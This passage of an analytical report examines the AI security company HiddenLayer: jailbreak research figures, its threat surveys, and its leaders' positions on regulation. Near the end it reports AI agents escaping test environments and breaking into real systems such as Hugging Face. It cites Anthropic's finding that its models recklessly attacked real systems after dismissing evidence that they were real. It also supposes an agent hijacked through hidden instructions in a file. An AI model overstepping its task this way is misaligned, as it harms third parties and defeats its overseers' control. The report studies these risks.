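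No outside test of this jailbreak on current models appears to be public. Broader research supports the weaker claim that determined attackers can still break most models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said the team had broken every model it tried. But one model took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

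Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models and found that single-message attacks succeeded between about 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could keep trying over a conversation, the range was about 8% to 88%. The low averages for some models make it harder to accept without evidence that an old, published jailbreak works everywhere, especially as developers have had plenty of time to train against it. They don't rule out one unusually good attack, however. If "still works" means that HiddenLayer can adapt the original idea to each new model, the claim is more believable but less striking.

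### The yearly surveys

HiddenLayer's annual threat reports are a different kind of evidence because their headline numbers come from surveys. For the 2026 edition, the company surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. Its announcement doesn't explain how it recruited them (HiddenLayer, 2026), so it's unclear whether they represent companies in general or mostly people who already worry about AI security.

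The announcement words its most quotable result, about AI agents, in two ways. At the top, it says agents "account for more than 1 in 8 reported AI breaches". Further down, it says one in eight reported breaches "is now linked to agentic systems". Being linked to a breach is a much weaker claim than accounting for it, and the announcement doesn't define either term.

The figure is also a share of breaches, not of companies. Business Journal Daily misreported it as "1 in 8 companies" when it repeated the announcement. The difference matters because the announcement doesn't give the number of breaches. If 100 of the 250 respondents had each reported one, the figure would be based on about 13 answers. Even with a random sample, the true share could then be anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

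The survey found that 31% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the past 12 months. The March announcement wrongly called this "over a third", and the funding announcement in September corrected it to "nearly a third". The survey also found that 53% admitted to having withheld reports of breaches for fear of a backlash. This figure is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means that more than half of the organisations had an AI breach to hide, but respondents may have understood "breach" very broadly.

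Respondents most often blamed breaches on malware in public model and code repositories, at 35%. That seems high given that Düzgün found only a handful of malicious models, but the category also includes ordinary code, which could account for most of the 35%.

According to the 2026 report, 96% of organisations consider AI critical to their core operations. A 2023 study by the research firm Forrester, with just over 150 respondents, gave the same figure for AI's importance. Opinion may still have changed, because with samples this small, chance could hide a difference of about four percentage points, and a figure of 96% has little room to rise. Companies use AI far more than they did in 2023, so a question that gets the same answer in both years is probably a poor measure of how much they depend on it.

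Surveys like these can show what security staff worry about and what they plan to buy. They can also reveal trends, if the questions and the type of respondent stay the same. For example, the share of respondents who called employees' unapproved use of AI a definite or probable problem rose from 61% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. Surveys can't establish how often breaches happen, because respondents may not know about a breach, may not disclose it, or may disagree about what counts as one.

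HiddenLayer also chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise. The main worries in the 2026 announcement are unapproved AI, infected downloads and agents, and the company sells a product for each of them.

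## What do its leaders say about AI risk and regulation?

HiddenLayer's leaders have argued since 2023 that AI needs its own kind of security, but they have been less consistent about whether the law should require it. Chief security and trust officer Malcolm Harkins has repeatedly asked for new rules. In a March 2025 article, the company favored self-regulation, and in autumn 2026 chief executive Chris Sestito argued for "technology policy" instead of AI policy.

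### What Harkins asked Congress for

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Six weeks later, Harkins (2023), in *Biden's AI Exec Order Is a Start, but We Must Safeguard Innovation*, called the order a critical first step and asked Congress to go further. He wanted a law requiring developers to build security and privacy into models from the start, and requiring protection against attacks while a model is in use. He also asked for better staff and tools at government agencies, and for scholarships and easier visas to increase the supply of AI security specialists.

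Harkins's request for protection in use closely matches what HiddenLayer sells. He wrote that this protection would take technology "specifically built to continuously analyze AI models' inputs and outputs". Seven weeks later he told NIST that HiddenLayer's flagship product monitored "the inputs and outputs of AI algorithms". He gave his job title in the article but didn't mention that his employer sold the technology he wanted Congress to require.

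### The letter to NIST

Harkins's letter to NIST of 1 February 2024, HiddenLayer (2024), is the company's most detailed statement of what it wants from government. He asked the agency to add AI-specific requirements to all its standards, starting with an inventory of the AI that organisations have bought, the AI they are building and the ready-made models their staff have downloaded. He suggested the number of data scientists on the payroll as one clue for compiling it.

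Harkins next recommended threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. He wanted organisations to do this with ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of methods for attacking AI, and wanted security tools to use it too. HiddenLayer contributes to ATLAS. Harkins also wanted organisations to ask their suppliers how they check models for malicious code and poisoned data (training data that someone has tampered with).

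The remaining requests cover testing models with deliberately manipulated inputs, protecting them at runtime, and preparing and rehearsing a response to attacks. Harkins also wanted suppliers to alert customers to attacks on the AI in their products.

Most of this is ordinary security practice applied to AI and is hard to object to. More contentiously, Harkins repeatedly asked NIST to require "purpose built" tools, meaning those made specifically for AI. A standard could instead set a goal and let each organisation decide how to meet it. For example, a bank might stop fraudsters from probing its fraud filter by limiting how many small payments a new account can make, without buying an AI security product.

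At the time of the letter, HiddenLayer didn't sell everything on the list. It added its discovery module almost two years later, and in March 2025 Harkins described its automated attack testing as a recent release. The company now sells products that address most of his requests. He may simply have been describing what he thought organisations needed, or the company may already have been planning these products.

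Some of the letter's evidence is weak. Harkins cited a survey in which 40% to 52% of respondents were handling threats to AI manually or still discussing what to do. He concluded that "most if not all AI in use today" had insufficient protection or none, which doesn't follow from a figure of about half. He also wrote that HiddenLayer had identified thousands of models in public collections with poisoned data, backdoors or malicious code, but the letter includes no list or breakdown of them. The scan of Hugging Face in November 2026 found far fewer, though its findings covered a narrower problem.

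Harkins ended by warning that responsible-AI practices, which cover issues such as bias, privacy and appropriate use, are necessary but are not security. The distinction is useful because a bank's lending model could treat every group of applicants fairly and still approve a fraudster who had learned which answers to give. HiddenLayer made the same point in June 2026, when it announced its work with Databricks.

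### Does the Cylance attack prove the need for special tools?

Harkins based the letter's main argument on the 2019 attack on Cylance. He wrote that the company had passed security assessments including SOC 2 (how a company protects customers' data), FedRAMP (cloud services sold to the US government) and PCI (payment cards). Neither these assessments nor any of Cylance's other controls stopped the attack.

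He had first-hand knowledge because he had run security at Cylance. In a 2025 podcast interview with ReversingLabs, a software security company, he said he had overseen product security and compliance there, and had already left when HiddenLayer's founders were dealing with the attack. The letter praises Cylance's "world class security team" without mentioning that he had led it. His old job also gives him a reason to blame the available controls rather than how his team used them.

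Harkins is right that the certifications didn't help, but they weren't meant to test whether someone could fool a malware detector. Their failure shows only that Cylance needed some other safeguard, which could have been a separate security product or a better model and tougher testing before release. Cylance responded by patching its product.

In the same interview, Harkins said that runtime protection would have let Cylance detect and prevent the attack. This is doubtful for the research stage, because Skylight's researchers did much of their work on a copy of the product, where a monitor at Cylance wouldn't necessarily have detected them. A monitor on customers' computers might have detected malware with a large amount of text from a game attached, but only if it was designed to check for that kind of change.

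Another of the letter's examples supports Harkins's case even less. In December 2022 an attacker published a malicious package with the same name as one used by PyTorch, a tool for building models. For several days, people who installed a test version of PyTorch on Linux also got software that stole passwords and access keys. The victims worked on AI, but this was an ordinary software supply-chain attack that a good general-purpose security tool might have caught.

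Harkins also argued that security tools had failed to keep up when companies moved to laptops, smartphones and cloud computing, and he expected the same with AI. He told ReversingLabs that he had compared the top 25 or so corporate security controls with known attacks on AI, and found that almost none were designed to stop those attacks. But he acknowledged that some makers of web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites, were extending them to catch simple prompt injections. If that continues, customers may get much of this protection from their existing suppliers.

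HiddenLayer would profit from a rule requiring purpose-built tools, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. People who understand a new kind of attack often start companies to stop it, so a financial interest is a poor reason to ignore them. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, and Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, also argued that AI security is more than conventional cybersecurity with AI added, though Gray Swan sells AI security too. The CERT Coordination Center, which had nothing to sell, also treated Cylance's flaw as an example of a general weakness in machine learning. That supports requiring AI-specific testing and monitoring, but not requiring the purchase of a separate product.

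### After Biden's order

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. In the HiddenLayer article *Why Revoking Biden's AI Executive Order Won't Change Course for CISOs*, Pearcy (2025) argued that this changed little for chief information security officers because federal agencies had finished the studies Biden ordered, many companies had adopted their own rules, and state and privacy laws still applied. Pearcy added that attackers would keep targeting AI whatever the federal policy.

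The point about state law still held in March 2026, when Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* found that state law drove most companies' AI obligations. An executive order can't cancel a state law, though it can discourage states from passing new ones.

But most of the laws that Pearcy listed, from California, Illinois and Colorado, concern privacy, transparency and discrimination, which are largely the subjects that Harkins had told NIST not to confuse with security. A newer Illinois law comes closer to what he wanted. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, from January 2027 it will require large developers of advanced AI to protect their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and tampering.

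Pearcy also wrote that "self-regulation remains the best way to mitigate risks". Three days later ReversingLabs published its interview with Harkins, whose position is hard to reconcile with Pearcy's as company policy. He called for something close to "a Sarbanes Oxley for cybersecurity". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes executives certify their companies' financial reports. Under Harkins's version, companies would have to attest that they were doing their best to prevent the technology they make and use from seriously harming shareholders, customers and potentially society.

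In the interview, Harkins complained that companies treat compliance as the goal, when meeting a payment-card standard only shows that they can accept cards. They could treat the attestation he proposes the same way. He would probably reply that his version is about preventing serious harm, and so is harder to satisfy with paperwork. He could also cite an example of openness from his time running security at Intel, when he took an intrusion to the company's lawyers and Intel disclosed it to investors in 2010.

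### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. According to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), it creates a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government and a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers.

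HiddenLayer doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the order. Its newsroom announcements from 17 June to the autumn don't mention it, though the company may have commented in the first two weeks.

The order relies on cooperation and doesn't require companies to protect the AI they use, so it is far from what Harkins asked Congress for in 2023. It also weakens Pearcy's argument that policy was broadly continuous. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden's had placed on developers. Pearcy may still have been right about the daily work of security chiefs, who face the same attacks under either president.

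### European law

HiddenLayer has published explanations of the EU's AI Act without clearly supporting or opposing it. In *The EU AI Act* (2024), the company credited the law with building trust and giving companies one set of rules across Europe. It also warned that compliance costs could slow product launches and burden small companies most.

In *Governing Agentic AI*, Purewal (2025) identified six areas where the Act might need reinterpreting or expanding to cover AI agents. The most interesting is human oversight, which the Act requires for high-risk systems, although companies use agents largely to reduce human involvement. Purewal suggested controls such as approval thresholds, so that an agent could issue a small refund alone but would need a person to approve a large one.

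Another supposed gap, the lack of a definition of "agentic systems", is less serious because, as Purewal acknowledges, the Act's language already covers autonomous AI. The article presents HiddenLayer's AI Detection and Response as a way to help with four of the six areas. It doesn't discuss Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. The omission is surprising because Article 15 is probably the part of the Act closest to what Harkins wanted from Congress and NIST.

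### Are people the main danger?

Sestito set out his views in autumn 2026 on the ZeroSum podcast. HiddenLayer's promotional summary of the episode includes only two short quotations from him, so most of the positions below are in the company's words.

Sestito says AI's biggest threat is bad people, and companies that use AI without controls, rather than a model "deciding to go rogue". "Every single person with a bad motivation is now a capable hacker," he said. His emphasis seems to have shifted. In an earlier podcast, according to a summary on HiddenLayer's website, he explained why data poisoning is "one of the most urgent threats facing humanity".

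There is good evidence that AI is helping attackers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In a briefing on the June order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also warned of AI that can find unknown flaws and carry out complex attacks "with minimal human input".

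Even so, "every single person" is an exaggeration. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This supports Sestito's complaint about carelessness, but it's awkward for a company that sells specialised protection. HiddenLayer's products mainly protect AI systems, so they would do little to protect an ordinary web server against an attacker using AI, and such attacks are much of the danger Sestito describes.

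The evidence that models themselves can be dangerous has also grown. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, it emerged in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Reports of similar behaviour by other developers' models followed, and one account put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. In August, a panel in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* discussed how governments should respond.

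Anthropic examined four break-ins by its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

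Sestito could fairly reply that people had set up those tests badly, but that doesn't explain why the models ignored the evidence in front of them, and nobody involved wanted to attack a real company. Whether these cases count as "going rogue" depends on the definition. They don't show models secretly plotting against their makers, but they do show that models have already done serious damage that nobody asked for. Sestito may be right that criminals cause more harm today, but that's a poor reason to neglect the risk of such damage, especially as companies give agents more freedom.

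### Who should provide the guardrails?

Sestito also argues that guardrails, the limits that stop a model or agent from doing harm, shouldn't come from the company that builds the model. The obvious reason is a conflict of interest, since a developer that wants to release a model quickly may be too easy on it. Its staff may also share the same blind spots.

But developers, unlike outsiders, can study a model's internal workings and training data, and retrain it to remove a weakness. An outside product often has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Sestito's experience at Cylance shows the value of access, since by his account he and his co-founders led the repair from inside the company that had built the model.

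HiddenLayer's product for coding agents can block only what the agent's platform allows it to block, so it depends partly on the developer. The company also helps a leading model developer protect its users, which suggests that in practice it works alongside developers rather than replacing them.

Guardrails that customers buy also don't protect against a model that its developer is still testing. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and only OpenAI or an outside inspector with access to its tests could have stopped them there. Sestito's view is more defensible if it means that developers' guardrails shouldn't be the only ones.

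### Technology policy and responsibility

HiddenLayer's summary doesn't explain what Sestito means by "technology policy". He may mean that the law should deal with harmful acts whatever tool someone uses. The other quotation supports this reading. He said that if bad code fired a missile, "it wouldn't be Python's fault", referring to the programming language. He has discussed regulation on at least two other podcasts. The description of Information Security Forum's *Stay Ahead or Fall Behind* mentions his concern about fragmented rules, and the description of CyberScoop's *Are enterprises having the right AI security conversations?* says he offers recommendations for regulators, but neither gives details.

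Existing law covers a lot. The June order directs prosecutors to use general laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud, none written for AI. General laws also stay useful longer than rules tied to one kind of model. But Sestito's position is in tension with Harkins's requests for AI-specific requirements, and with the company's argument that AI differs enough from other software to need special protection. These positions could be compatible if the law imposed a general duty to secure technology and companies used AI-specific tools to meet it.

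The comparison with Python is also imperfect. Python carries out the instructions a programmer writes, which its makers don't control. A model's developer trains it to behave in certain ways, and an agent can take steps that neither its user nor its developer intended, so it would be odd to always excuse the developer.

Sestito also discussed who should be accountable when an agent breaks the law, though the summary doesn't include his answer. Suppose a company's coding agent reads a file containing hidden instructions from an attacker and breaks into another firm's server. The attacker is clearly to blame, but may be impossible to find. The company could be at fault for giving the agent too much access, and the developer for selling an agent that was easy to hijack. If there was no attacker and the agent took a reckless shortcut, there may be no one to prosecute, because the main US hacking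 offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. The victim would probably have to sue for negligence. Harkins's attestation might help, since it would record what the developer and the company using the agent had promised to do.
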